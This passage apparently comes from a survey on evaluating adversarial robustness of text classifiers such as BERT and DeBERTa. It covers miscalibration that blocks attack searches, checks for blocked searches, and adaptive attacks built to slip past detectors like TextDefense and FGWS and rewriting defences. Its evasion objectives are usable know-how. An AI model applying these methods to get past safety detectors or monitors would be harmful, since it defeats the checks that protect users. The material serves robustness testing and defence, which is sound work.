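| Substitution tried | z | True label's probability, T = 1 | Shortfall from 100%, T = 0.05 |
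|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 95.3% | 9 × 10⁻²⁵% |
| First | 1.6 | 83.2% | 1 × 10⁻¹²% |
| Second | 1.8 | 85.8% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴% |
| Third | 2.1 | 89.1% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷% |
| Fourth | 2.2 | 90.0% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸% |

At T = 1, the first substitution is clearly the best. At T = 0.05, the differences are too small to store. Most such software uses 32-bit numbers, which have no value between about 0.99999994 and 1, so all five probabilities become exactly 1. Because no substitute lowers the stored probability, TextFooler keeps none of them. The first three together would take z to −0.5 and change the label, but the attack never combines them.

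### Raina's experiments

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried this on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, using the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (called MR in earlier sections). They took an ordinary trained model, divided its logits by a very small temperature, and re-ran four standard attacks at their default settings. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, because this scaling doesn't change the predicted class. Accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler, from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug. It rose less under BAE, from 31.39% to 37.71%.

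None of this gain is real, because the two models agree on the label for every text. On AG News, which has four labels, the same trick raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%.

TextFooler still succeeded on about a third of the film reviews, probably in large part because a single substitution is enough to change the label of many short reviews. The attack can still detect a changed label, whatever the temperature, but it can no longer build up several substitutions that don't change the label on their own.

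Raina and colleagues attribute the failure to the narrow range of the scores, which they say makes the signal noisy. For TextFooler and two labels, a narrow range alone should do no harm. The shortfalls in the table are tiny but still in the right order, so with unlimited precision the attack would choose the same words at any temperature. Rounding seems the better explanation. In their experiment, TextFooler's first ranking of the words on the overconfident model had a correlation of only 0.29 with its ranking on the ordinary one, where 1 would mean the same order. (With more than two labels, temperature can change the order even without rounding, because the true label's probability depends on several other logits.)

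A very high temperature had a smaller effect. It left the model's average confidence at 50.00007%, and accuracy under TextFooler rose only to 20.98%. About a dozen distinct 32-bit numbers fit between that average and the 50% boundary, so the confidence scores still give the attack some coarse guidance.

### How training can do it by accident

Few developers would set an extreme temperature on purpose, but a published training method can cause the same overconfidence. Raina and colleagues adapted DDi, an adversarial training method from image research, and found that the resulting text classifiers gave almost every prediction close to 100% confidence. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradient to the same length at every training step.

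In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the model fits its data, and the steps shrink with it. With normalisation, the steps don't shrink, so training probably keeps pushing the logits apart long after the model predicts the right labels. Gradient clipping, a more common practice that shortens only unusually long gradients, left average confidence at about 97%, the same as with no adjustment.

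The table shows percentage accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under the TextFooler attack. PGD training is an older form of adversarial training in which the word vectors are shifted slightly to cause errors. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Model | Average confidence, unaltered texts | Scores as served | After recalibration | After temperature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.08 | 17.82 | 17.80 | – |
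| Same model, very low temperature | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 | 17.82 |
| Same model, very high temperature | 50.00 | 20.98 | 21.89 | 17.82 |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 | – |
| PGD training | 97.56 | 19.92 | 19.90 | – |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 99.96 | 58.02 | 17.73 | – |
| DDi | 99.97 | 56.54 | 18.36 | 18.88 |

The model in the fourth row had no adversarial training, yet normalising its gradients raised its accuracy under attack to 47.22%, far above the 19.92% that PGD training achieved without normalisation. Someone who compared an ordinary model with one that had both PGD training and normalised gradients would have credited the adversarial training with a gain of 40 points.

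### Undoing it

The last two columns come from two ways of restoring the scores. For simple recalibration, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fits the model's confidence to the correct labels on a set of unaltered validation texts:

T_a = the T that minimises Σᵢ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; T).

The attack was run on the model with its logits divided by a temperature, T_a, and the resulting texts were then tested on the model as served. Temperature never changes the predicted label, so both versions misclassify the same texts.

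Their second method, adversarial temperature search, looks directly for the temperature at which the attack lowers accuracy most. Accuracy under attack is high at very low and very high temperatures and lowest somewhere between, so a standard search for a minimum finds this temperature. They ran the search with DeepWordBug on validation texts and used the resulting temperature for all four attacks. Each temperature tried requires one full attack.

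Recalibration removed nearly all the apparent gain from overconfidence. Afterwards, PGD training with normalised gradients was no better than the ordinary model under TextFooler, but it was still about five points ahead under PWWS (25.20% against 20.42%) and DeepWordBug (25.74% against 20.11%). PGD training without normalisation had given about the same benefit, so this remaining gain is probably real and due to the adversarial training.

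Recalibration failed on the model with the very high temperature. Average confidence afterwards was still 50.00004%, so the fit had not moved the scores into a useful range. Raina and colleagues explain that the right temperature lay in a narrow interval between 0 and 1, which their optimiser had trouble finding. When they used a temperature search instead, accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.82%.

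A blocked search can also lead a builder to choose the weaker of two defences. Raina and colleagues varied how many steps DDi takes to find each harmful shift during training. As served, the three-step version looked better than the seven-step one under PWWS (61.07% against 40.06%), but after recalibration it was worse (23.08% against 31.21%). The results varied widely between training seeds.

The paper's figures for ASCC, another adversarial training method, need some caution. The recalibrated ASCC results with normalised gradients match those without normalisation to the last digit, including the standard deviations. Separately trained models are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other.

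### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence: train the model at a high temperature, then use it at the usual T = 1. The high temperature brings the probabilities closer together during training, so the model learns logits that are further apart. At T = 1 those logits produce extreme confidence, which is the problem the paper describes, so they recalibrated the model before measuring the defence's effect. On Rotten Tomatoes, training at T = 200 raised accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On the full AG News training set, training at T = 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%, and they couldn't explain why the results differed.

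Wang and Lin included this defence in their 2025 benchmark, training at T = 10, and ranked it and their own variant of it above all the other defences for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They describe running their attacks at default settings and don't mention recalibrating the scores. If they ran the trained models at T = 1, blocked searches may account for some of that lead. Re-running the attacks on recalibrated versions of the models would show whether they did. The same doubt applies to *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025), which reports "enormous robustness" against gradient-based attacks in image classifiers trained at high temperatures.

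Other recent work on text classifiers uses temperature for different purposes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) rescaled the scores of two detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in text that a chatbot reads) to see whether poor calibration explained their false alarms. Rescaling roughly halved the calibration error, but the detectors still flagged 38.25% and 47.02% of a set of difficult harmless texts, as before. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) applied temperature scaling to models that screen chatbot conversations, and measured how consistently they scored paraphrases. Neither experiment tests whether an attack's search was blocked, so Raina's advice to make this check routine in robustness tests doesn't yet seem to be widely followed.

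### Five checks

An evaluator can run the following checks in order, starting with the cheapest remedy for the commonest fault.

| Check | Sign of a blocked search | What the opposite result means |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the scores and re-run the attack | Accuracy under attack falls sharply | Extreme confidence was not the obstacle |
| Attack with labels only | It does more damage than the attack that uses scores | Little, unless the label-only attack is a strong one |
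| Replay examples from an undefended model | They cause more errors than the re-run attack | Normal for a working attack |
| Raise the query budget and loosen the limits | Accuracy stays high whatever the attack may change | If accuracy keeps falling, the first budget was too small |
| Run a test with a known answer | The attack misses an example that must exist | The attack can find examples of the planted kind |

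Raina and colleagues recommend simple recalibration as the minimum for any robustness test, but a temperature fitted to unaltered texts can be a bad choice for altered ones. *Poisoned into Action* (2026), which studied models that choose actions in a workflow, fitted a temperature of 0.15 to clean inputs. This lowered the average loss on new clean inputs from 0.13 to 0.0007 but raised it from 2.25 to 13.51 on inputs with injected instructions. A temperature that low makes a model more confident, which can make a blocked search even harder. It is safer to try a range of temperatures on both sides of 1 and count a text as broken if the attack succeeds at any of them.

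More flexible recalibration does not make this check more reliable. Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which can change the ranking of the labels as well as the spread of their probabilities. For DDi, accuracy under TextFooler was 38.77% with Platt scaling, with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs, compared with 18.36% with temperature scaling alone.

All this requires the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. If a deployed system reports a probability of exactly 1, changing the temperature can't recover the lost information. Someone who owns the model can let the attack compare logits directly.

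Changing the temperature does not change any predicted label, so it does not affect an attack that uses only labels. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) describes one that works within a budget of 1,000 queries. The attack swaps in random synonyms until the label changes, then moves the text back towards the original while keeping the wrong label. To do this, it adjusts the shifts between the old and new word vectors, with penalties for large shifts and for many changed words.

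TextHoaxer's random start alone reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1.0%, and the later steps only improved the quality of the texts. On average, the attack changed 11.9% of the words, and the resulting texts had a similarity of 67.3% to the originals. The 1.0% isn't comparable with a TextFooler result, because TextFooler rejects every text below a preset similarity, whereas TextHoaxer tries to maximise similarity. To compare them fairly, the evaluator should apply TextFooler's limits to TextHoaxer's output and count only the texts that pass. If TextHoaxer still does better, even though it uses only the model's labels, the model's scores are misdirecting TextFooler's search.

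A chatbot used as a classifier may not output probabilities. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) shows that an attacker can instead ask the model how confident it is and use the reply to guide word substitutions.

A static evaluation can help diagnose a blocked search, because a working attack on the defended model should find more errors than replaying examples saved from another model. Raina and colleagues tested the DDi model on adversarial examples saved from the ordinary DeBERTa and measured these accuracies, in per cent.

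| Attack | Re-run on DDi | Replayed on DDi | Re-run after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 39.18 | 48.91 | 31.80 |
| TextFooler | 56.54 | 52.47 | 18.36 |
| PWWS | 61.07 | 50.00 | 23.08 |
| DeepWordBug | 66.73 | 48.53 | 22.89 |

For three of the four attacks, the replayed examples did more damage than the attack that had queried DDi directly. The model trained at a high temperature shows the normal pattern because Raina and colleagues attacked it after recalibration. It kept 46.90% accuracy on replayed TextFooler examples but only 26.83% when they re-ran the attack. They present the DDi result as evidence that replaying is no substitute for recalibration, and replaying does give a poor estimate of robustness. It works well as a warning that a search was blocked, though it can miss a blocked search, as BAE shows, because few replayed examples may transfer.

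Several warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list for attacks on image classifiers also apply to text. An attack with no limit on its changes should succeed every time, so if it still fails, it is not working properly. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a guided search misses, and loosening the limits should make the attack succeed clearly more often.

TextFooler stops when it runs out of words to replace, so a larger query budget helps only if the evaluator also widens the search. She can allow more synonyms per word, try several random orders for replacing the words, or keep the ten best candidates at each step instead of one. She can then remove the similarity limit. The resulting texts may be nonsense and don't count as adversarial examples, but if the classifier still gets most of them right, the attack needs repair before its results under the proper limits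 can be used as evidence about the defence.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attack on a model for which they know an adversarial example exists. They do this for each test image.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image, and one or more copies altered as much as the rules allow.
2. Keep the defended network except for its last layer, and train a new last layer to give the first group one label and the second group another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
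3. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original's, because some weak attacks fail when logits are very large or very small.
4. Run the attack on the original image. The strongly altered copies are valid adversarial examples, so a good attack should find one of them or something similar.
5. Try the same number of random changes. If these succeed nearly as often, the test is too easy.

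An attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. If the defence has a detector, the attack must pass twice, first with planted examples that the detector accepts, then with the goal reversed and planted examples that the detector rejects. This catches attacks that ignore the detector.

In 11 of 13 published evaluations of image defences, the original attack failed the test. One of these attacks succeeded on only 4% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues found a bug that let the model's behaviour change during the attack. After they fixed it and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

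Passing the test proves less than failing it, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the test was too easy. In the other, the attack aimed away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes turned a wrong prediction into a right one. The test can't reveal that error because the new last layer always labels the original image correctly.

For text, the planted example would have to be a version of the review that the attack's synonyms and limits allow. Building one for every review takes some work, but Raina's first experiment suggests a much simpler test. The evaluator can run the undefended classifier at a temperature that gives it the defended model's average confidence. The temperature doesn't change the classifier's true weaknesses, so the attack should reduce its accuracy as far as before. TextFooler at its default settings fails this test on Rotten Tomatoes,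 because it leaves accuracy at 54.35% instead of 17.82% or less.

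## Designing an attack for a detector or a rewriting defence

A re-run attack queries the defended model but is otherwise the same attack used on an ordinary classifier. It tries to change the label, using the probability of the true label to guide its search and its usual list of substitutes to edit the text. This may be enough against a retrained classifier, but the attack cannot specifically target a detector or a rewriter. A tailored attack can change the success criterion, the score that guides the search, or the edits the search can try.

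### A wrong label that the detector accepts

Let D(x′) be the detector's suspicion score for an altered text, and suppose the system rejects anything above a threshold τ. The attacker then succeeds only if

F(x′) ≠ y, D(x′) ≤ τ, and x′ stays within the constraints.

Without the middle condition, this is the ordinary definition of an adversarial example. The tests of RDE and ADDMU described earlier applied that condition only to the finished texts, not during the attack's search.

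Suppose a review has three permitted versions that the classifier gets wrong, with suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the system rejects anything above 0.5. An attack that looks only for a wrong label returns the first one it finds. If that is the version scoring 0.9, the evaluator records a detection and moves on to the next review, even though the version scoring 0.3 would have escaped detection. A detector could therefore catch 95% of the examples this attack returns even if most reviews had a misclassified version that it would accept.

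The easiest repair is to keep the standard search and change its stopping rule, so that it continues until the text is both mislabelled and accepted. But a greedy search then learns only whether the detector rejected a text, not whether the last substitution made the text more or less suspicious. A stronger attack also uses the detector's score, for example by minimising

J(x′) = F_y(x′) + λ · max(0, D(x′) − τ),

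where F_y is the probability of the true label and λ sets the weight of the detector. The second term falls to zero once the detector accepts the text, so the attack wastes no changes on making an accepted text look even more innocent. If λ is too small, the attack ignores the detector. If it is too large, the attack may never leave the original text, which the detector usually accepts already. An evaluator can try several values and count the text as broken if any of them works.

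### Thirteen defences, most of which had already faced adaptive attacks

The best evidence that tailoring an attack to the defence matters comes from outside text classification. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences, most of them for image classifiers, from three leading machine-learning conferences. They chose defences that each illustrated a clear idea, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. They reported every defence they chose, whatever the result. All 13 were less robust than their designers had claimed, and the designers of 12 confirmed the findings.

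Most of these designers had tested their defences against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, or had built their attack around a score that didn't match the attacker's real goal. Three of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed against detectors are directly relevant to text.

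*The Odds are Odd* proposes a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the gaps between the labels' raw scores change too much. Its designers claimed that it caught 71.4% of adversarial images. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an image can fail this check for two opposite reasons. It may lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes its label, or the classifier may be abnormally confident about it. Standard attacks produce one fault or the other, so Tramèr's team took an ordinary image from a different class and altered the attacked image until the classifier's raw scores for the two matched. The detector then caught only 17%, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When the team also averaged this goal over the noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

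The same idea could improve the far-boundary test for text, where the attack's examples may bunch just above the required confidence. The attack could instead match the raw scores of a randomly chosen ordinary text from a different class.

Another detector accepts an image only if noise leaves the prediction unchanged and a short attack can still change it. Its designers had tried to defeat both checks with an attack score with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term outweighed the rest, and used a much simpler attack instead. They made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original in ever smaller steps until it passed both checks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% with no detections. A text version could start from a text that the classifier mislabels with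 high confidence and restore the original words one at a time, checking the detector's result after each change, which would also leave fewer words changed.

The third case is the most instructive, because Tramèr and colleagues thought that the designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defence has a separate detector for each label and uses only the one for the label the classifier predicts. The designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among the wrong labels, even if the system would never use that detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong label at a time and raised only that label's detector score. At a 5% false-positive rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

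From these cases they conclude that an evaluator should find the defence's "weakest links" and attack them with the simplest method that works. They also warn against reusing their attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, an automated set of image attacks, only partly broke two defences that they had broken completely. Running a fixed list of attacks from TextAttack has the same limitation. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly reported that most of the large language model defences it examined failed under adaptive attack, despite strong published results.

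### A detector that looks for rare words

FGWS, the detector that replaces rare words with common ones and checks whether the classifier's probability changes, assumes that attacks put in rare words. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, tested this by giving each word w the value

φ(w) = ln(1 + number of times w occurs in the training data).

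When PWWS attacked BERT on IMDB, the words it replaced had an average log frequency (natural log) of 6.9 and their substitutes 4.6, so a typical substitute was about ten times rarer. In "A clever blend of fact and fiction", PWWS replaced "clever" with "ingenious", "blend" with "blending" and "fiction" with "fabrication". The words "blending" and "fabrication" never occur in the training data.

The detector did well on such texts, with F1 scores of up to 93.7 when BERT was the classifier. With RoBERTa as the classifier and false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, it caught 33.6% to 90.0% of the adversarial texts on IMDB and 31.7% to 67.2% on SST-2. But the attacks had queried only the classifier, so they got no feedback that would steer them away from rare words.

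Another experiment in the paper suggests that attacks can succeed without choosing the rarest words. Mozes and colleagues built an attack that always tries the rarest candidate word and keeps it if the true label's probability falls. It fooled BERT on 54.6% of IMDB reviews, while a simple attack that picks the synonym with the largest effect on the classifier fooled it on 71.5%. Both attacks could change at most 20% of the words. They drew on different lists of candidates, so the comparison is rough, but the rarity of the substituted words seems to be partly a by-product of the search.

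The obvious assumption to attack is therefore that substitutes are rare. The far-boundary test does not target this assumption. Mozes and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which the attacks could use only substitutes as frequent as the words they replaced. This weakened the attacks, but the paper gives no figures.

The restriction is tighter than an attacker needs, because FGWS replaces only words that fall below a frequency threshold. "Clever" occurs about 260 times in the SST-2 training data. With a threshold of 20, FGWS would not replace a substitute that occurs 50 times, although it is about five times rarer. Even a substitute below the threshold does not expose the attack if replacing it barely changes the classifier's probability. A tailored attack would therefore allow any substitute and use the detector's score to decide which to keep.

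An attack that fools the classifier less often can still get more errors past the detector. Suppose an unrestricted attack fools the classifier on 60% of texts and the detector catches 80% of those, leaving 12% of all texts as undetected errors. If a restricted attack fools the classifier on only 30% of texts but the detector catches only 10% of those, 27% of all texts become undetected errors. A reader needs both the attack's success rate against the classifier and the detector's catch rate to tell whether the restriction helped or hurt the attacker.

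### TextDefense and its adaptive test

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, went further and ran nine attacks on behalf of an attacker who knows about the detector. TextDefense deletes each word in turn and records the change sᵢ in the predicted label's probability. It then computes

H = −Σᵢ |sᵢ| log |sᵢ|

and rejects the text if H is above a threshold. The idea is that an ordinary text depends on a few words or on none in particular, whereas in an adversarial text many words matter, including irrelevant ones.

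Shen and colleagues let the attacker change at most 20% of the words. The catch rate in the table was measured on saved TextBugger and TextFooler examples. The fourth column estimates how often TextFooler would cause an undetected error if it were not adapted to the detector. It is TextFooler's success rate without the detector, multiplied by the share of saved examples that the detector missed.

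| Threshold | Ordinary texts flagged | Saved examples caught | Undetected errors, attack ignores detector | TextFooler success, adaptive test | Texts that survived all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 17% | 100% | about 0% | 11.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 98% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 64.6% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 97% | 2.5% | 30.8% | 53.4% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 95% | 4.1% | 36.7% | 45.0% |
| No detector | – | – | 82.9% | 82.9% | 8.2% |

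At a threshold of 0.06, the adaptive test found about 12 times as many TextFooler errors as the catch rate implies. Shen and colleagues don't explain how the attack's search used the detector, but this gap suggests that the attack kept searching after the detector rejected a text. TextDefense still protected substantially against these attacks, since TextFooler succeeded on 82.9% of texts without it.

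The last column shows why an evaluator should run several attacks and count a text as broken if any of them succeeds. TextFooler, the strongest single attack at this threshold, succeeded on 30.8% of texts, but only 53.4% survived all nine attacks. The 75% survival rate at the strictest threshold may include texts that the system refuses to label. The detector rejects 17% of ordinary texts at that threshold, and the survival rate includes such texts if those rejected from the start count as survivors.

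Much of the measured robustness also depends on the 20% limit on changed words. In a separate comparison with adversarial training, which the paper describes as using the same threshold of 0.06, TextFooler succeeded on 59.5% of texts and TextBugger on 54.2%. The limit probably didn't apply there, since TextBugger changed 42% of the words on average.

In another experiment, which comes closer to targeting the detector's weakest assumption, Shen and colleagues ran the attacks until the true label's probability fell below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.20, TextDefense had an AUC of 93.0 against TextFooler. With a threshold of 0.02, the AUC fell to 66.2, and TextFooler still succeeded on 76.2% of texts while changing 23% of the words.

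The two-label classifier from the section on stopping points shows why. Suppose deleting a certain word moves the total evidence by 0.6 towards the true label. The deletion lowers the wrong label's probability by about 15 percentage points in the early-stopped text, where that label is at 62%, but by only 1.6 points in a text where it is at 98%. The word's contribution to H falls from 0.28 to 0.07 (using natural logarithms), so the more confidently the classifier errs, the harder it is to distinguish the text from ordinary text using TextDefense.

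Shen and colleagues respond that these texts are no longer acceptable English. An automatic grammar check passed only 21.8% of the TextFooler texts made with the value of 0.02, but it passed only 41.5% of those made with 0.20, so poor grammar was already common in the examples that the detector caught. They seem to have tested high confidence and the adaptive attack in separate experiments. A stronger test would combine the two, lowering H directly while staying within the 20% limit.

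### A text that is still misclassified after rewriting

For a rewriter T placed in front of the classifier, the attacker needs

F(T(x′)) ≠ y, with x′ within the constraints.

The constraints apply to x′, the text the attacker submits. If T then changes the meaning of an acceptable paraphrase, the defence caused the error and the attack should count as a success.

An attack that queries the rewriter and classifier together optimises the right objective, because it receives labels for the rewritten text, but its search may still work poorly. TextFooler ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the classifier's output. A rewriter may restore a deleted word or rephrase the sentence around the gap, in which case the ranking reflects the rewriter's changes as much as the word's importance. A tailored attack could rank each word by the effect of its best substitute after rewriting, and drop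 substitutes that the rewriter reliably undoes.

The closest example from images is ME-Net, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. It hides random pixels, reconstructs the image and classifies the result. To attack it, its designers computed gradients as if the rewriting left the image unchanged. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack, accuracy was 35% with an ordinary classifier and 50% with an adversarially trained one. When they averaged the gradients over 40 random masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives over 40%, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained model weaker.

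*Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Song and Qiu, 2022) applied a similar idea to text. (This Li also led the BERT-Attack team, but is not the Li of *Iron Sharpens Iron*.) The system makes ten copies of a text, masks random words and inserts extra masks, has BERT fill the gaps, and averages the classifier's probabilities across the copies. MaskPure later took much the same approach. The attacks queried the whole system. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

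| Dataset | Attack | Substitutes tried per word | No defence | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 12 | 20.4 | 81.5 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 50 | 2.8 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 48 | 3.2 | 44.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12 | 32.8 | 61.5 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 50 | 19.4 | 34.9 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 48 | 14.1 | 22.5 |

The defence lowered accuracy on clean text by less than two points on both datasets. Its benefit was large on IMDB and much smaller on the short articles of AG News.

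These results don't show how much the rewriting contributes, because the system also uses adversarial training and a single BERT trained both to fill gaps and to classify. Li and colleagues tested the parts separately in a smaller experiment on 100 IMDB reviews, using TextFooler with 12 substitutes per word. Undefended BERT was 10% accurate under this attack.

| Version of the defence | One rewritten copy | Several copies, averaged |
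|---|---|---|
| Separate rewriter and classifier | 20% | 72% |
| One model trained for both tasks | 45% | 76% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 63% | 86% |

Rewriting a text once, with no special training, raised accuracy by only ten points. Averaging several random copies added another 52 points. Some of that second gain is probably real, because a word that survives in one copy may disappear in another. But the system makes new random choices for every query, and the attack seems to have treated each noisy score as exact.

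Li and colleagues found that using more copies didn't improve accuracy under attack. They suggest that averaging over more copies smooths the score and exposes small differences between substitutes to the attack. If so, noise was hiding those differences when the system used fewer copies. The attack also stops at the first error, so the reported 51.0% could be too high or too low. A tailored attack would need the averaging and fresh draws described earlier for voting defences.

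The other rewriter in this comparison, ATINTER, was trained on examples from TextFooler and uses no masking. Gupta and colleagues did not limit the number of queries an attack could make, and they report the average number an attacker needs against each defence. This suggests that the attacks queried the defended system, though their account is less explicit than Li and colleagues'.

On SST-2, ATINTER's "adversarial accuracy" was more than four points higher than the best earlier defence's, and ATINTER lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for that defence. The rewriter trained on SST-2 also raised adversarial accuracy by over ten points when used without retraining in front of an AG News classifier. These figures aren't comparable with Li and colleagues', because adversarial accuracy leaves out texts that the model gets wrong before the attack.

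Gupta and colleagues also tested ATINTER against four attacks it had not seen in training, including one that misspells words. This is a good test of whether the rewriter has merely memorised TextFooler's substitutions, but all four were standard attacks, not designed to beat a rewriter. An adaptive attack would target the assumption that the rewriter recognises which words an attacker has changed. An evaluator could pass many small changes through the rewriter alone, note which ones it leaves in place, and use only those in the attack search. Because ATINTER can protect several classifiers without retraining, these changes might help an attacker against all of them.

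### Where tailoring stops

If a defence survives testing, the result shows only that the attacks tried so far have failed. No number of further failures would prove the defence secure, because a better attack might still break it. A critic can therefore always object that the evaluator should have tried one more attack, and designers can reasonably complain that no defence could ever meet that standard.

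Tramèr and colleagues accepted that an uncertified defence can only be evaluated empirically, but they gave reasons for stopping. Their attacks on the defence with one detector per label left 11% accuracy in one version and 37% in another. They thought a much larger drop unlikely because the defence was simple and showed no sign of masked gradients, and their attacks were simple too. Doubling the number of attack steps to 200 and starting from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Such checks can't rule out that a different kind of attack would do better, but they make it less likely that the existing one was stopped too early.

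An evaluator can list a text defence's assumptions and attack each one separately. For TextDefense, one test would use highly confident errors and another would use a search that lowers H. A defence that withstands both has much better support than one tested only on saved examples, though neither is guaranteed to be robust.

Tailoring attacks to each defence also makes defences harder to compare. A designer who spends a month attacking her own defence may report lower accuracy than one who spends an afternoon, even if hers is the stronger defence. Running a standard attack on both gives a common reference point, but a defence may score well only because it stops that particular attack. Tramèr and colleagues would keep such results in an appendix and judge the defence by the tailored attacks. Nearly all the designers in their study had tested adaptive attacks themselves and still overestimated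 their defences, which is a reason to have outsiders run the tailored attacks.

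## Keeping the attack fair and reporting the result

An evaluator can also make a defence look worse than it is by counting an error when the altered text truly belongs to the other category. This risk is greater with stronger attacks, because a search with more freedom finds more such texts.

### When the altered text means something else

In 2020 Morris and colleagues tested two synonym attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, the second of which evolves a population of altered texts. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the text's meaning, and proposed 4 as the lowest acceptable average. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

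TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler. It uses the same search, but raises the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, requires a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and runs a grammar checker on every change. The table shows how these stricter limits affected attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted |
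|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by 80 and 87 points on two sentence-pair tasks. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the success rate on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%.

Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to current synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The low success rates may partly reflect a shortage of substitutes to try, since a similarity threshold of 0.9 probably also rejects many acceptable synonyms. Their standard is also stricter than necessary for testing sentiment classifiers, because changing "funny" to "moving" in a film review alters its meaning but keeps it favourable.

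Some studies measured this more directly by asking people for the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of adversarial texts from nine attacks, compared with 88.78% of unaltered texts. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement with the correct label. On texts from two of the nine attacks, participants did little better than chance. *TCAB* (2022) had five workers rate each of 5,581 attacked texts and found that 67.6% kept their original label. One attack had changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic".

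In other checks, people judged the examples more harshly. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators accepted only 20.0% to 31.5% of the examples from three kinds of attack. In one case from that paper, BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate" in "I love the way that it took chances". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), raters tended to disagree that the new words kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

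These figures vary too much for an evaluator to use one as a correction, so she needs people to check a sample of her own examples, as Yin and colleagues did for ADDMU. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 texts and readers reject 25 of the 80 examples. On those 25 texts, the search stopped at an invalid example and might have found a valid one had it continued, so the evaluator can't assume the model would withstand the attack. Accuracy under attack is then between 20% and 45%. Stricter limits during the search narrow this range, because the attack discards bad candidates and continues.

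### The same limits for both models

An attack can raise its success rate by searching better or by changing more of the text. GAversary, the 2026 attack from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, does both. It keeps a population of altered texts, favours those closest to fooling the model, mixes their substitutions and adds new ones. Its search sets no minimum similarity and doesn't require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the word it replaces. The table compares it with BAE and with A2T, the attack behind Yoo and Qi's training method. The target is a word-level CNN, an older type of neural network, with 76.83% clean accuracy on MR.

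| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Average similarity | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 44.28% | 13.68% | 0.86 | 16 |
| BAE | 27.58% | 12.85% | 0.85 | 59 |
| GAversary | 5.82% | 21.37% | 0.83 | 92 |

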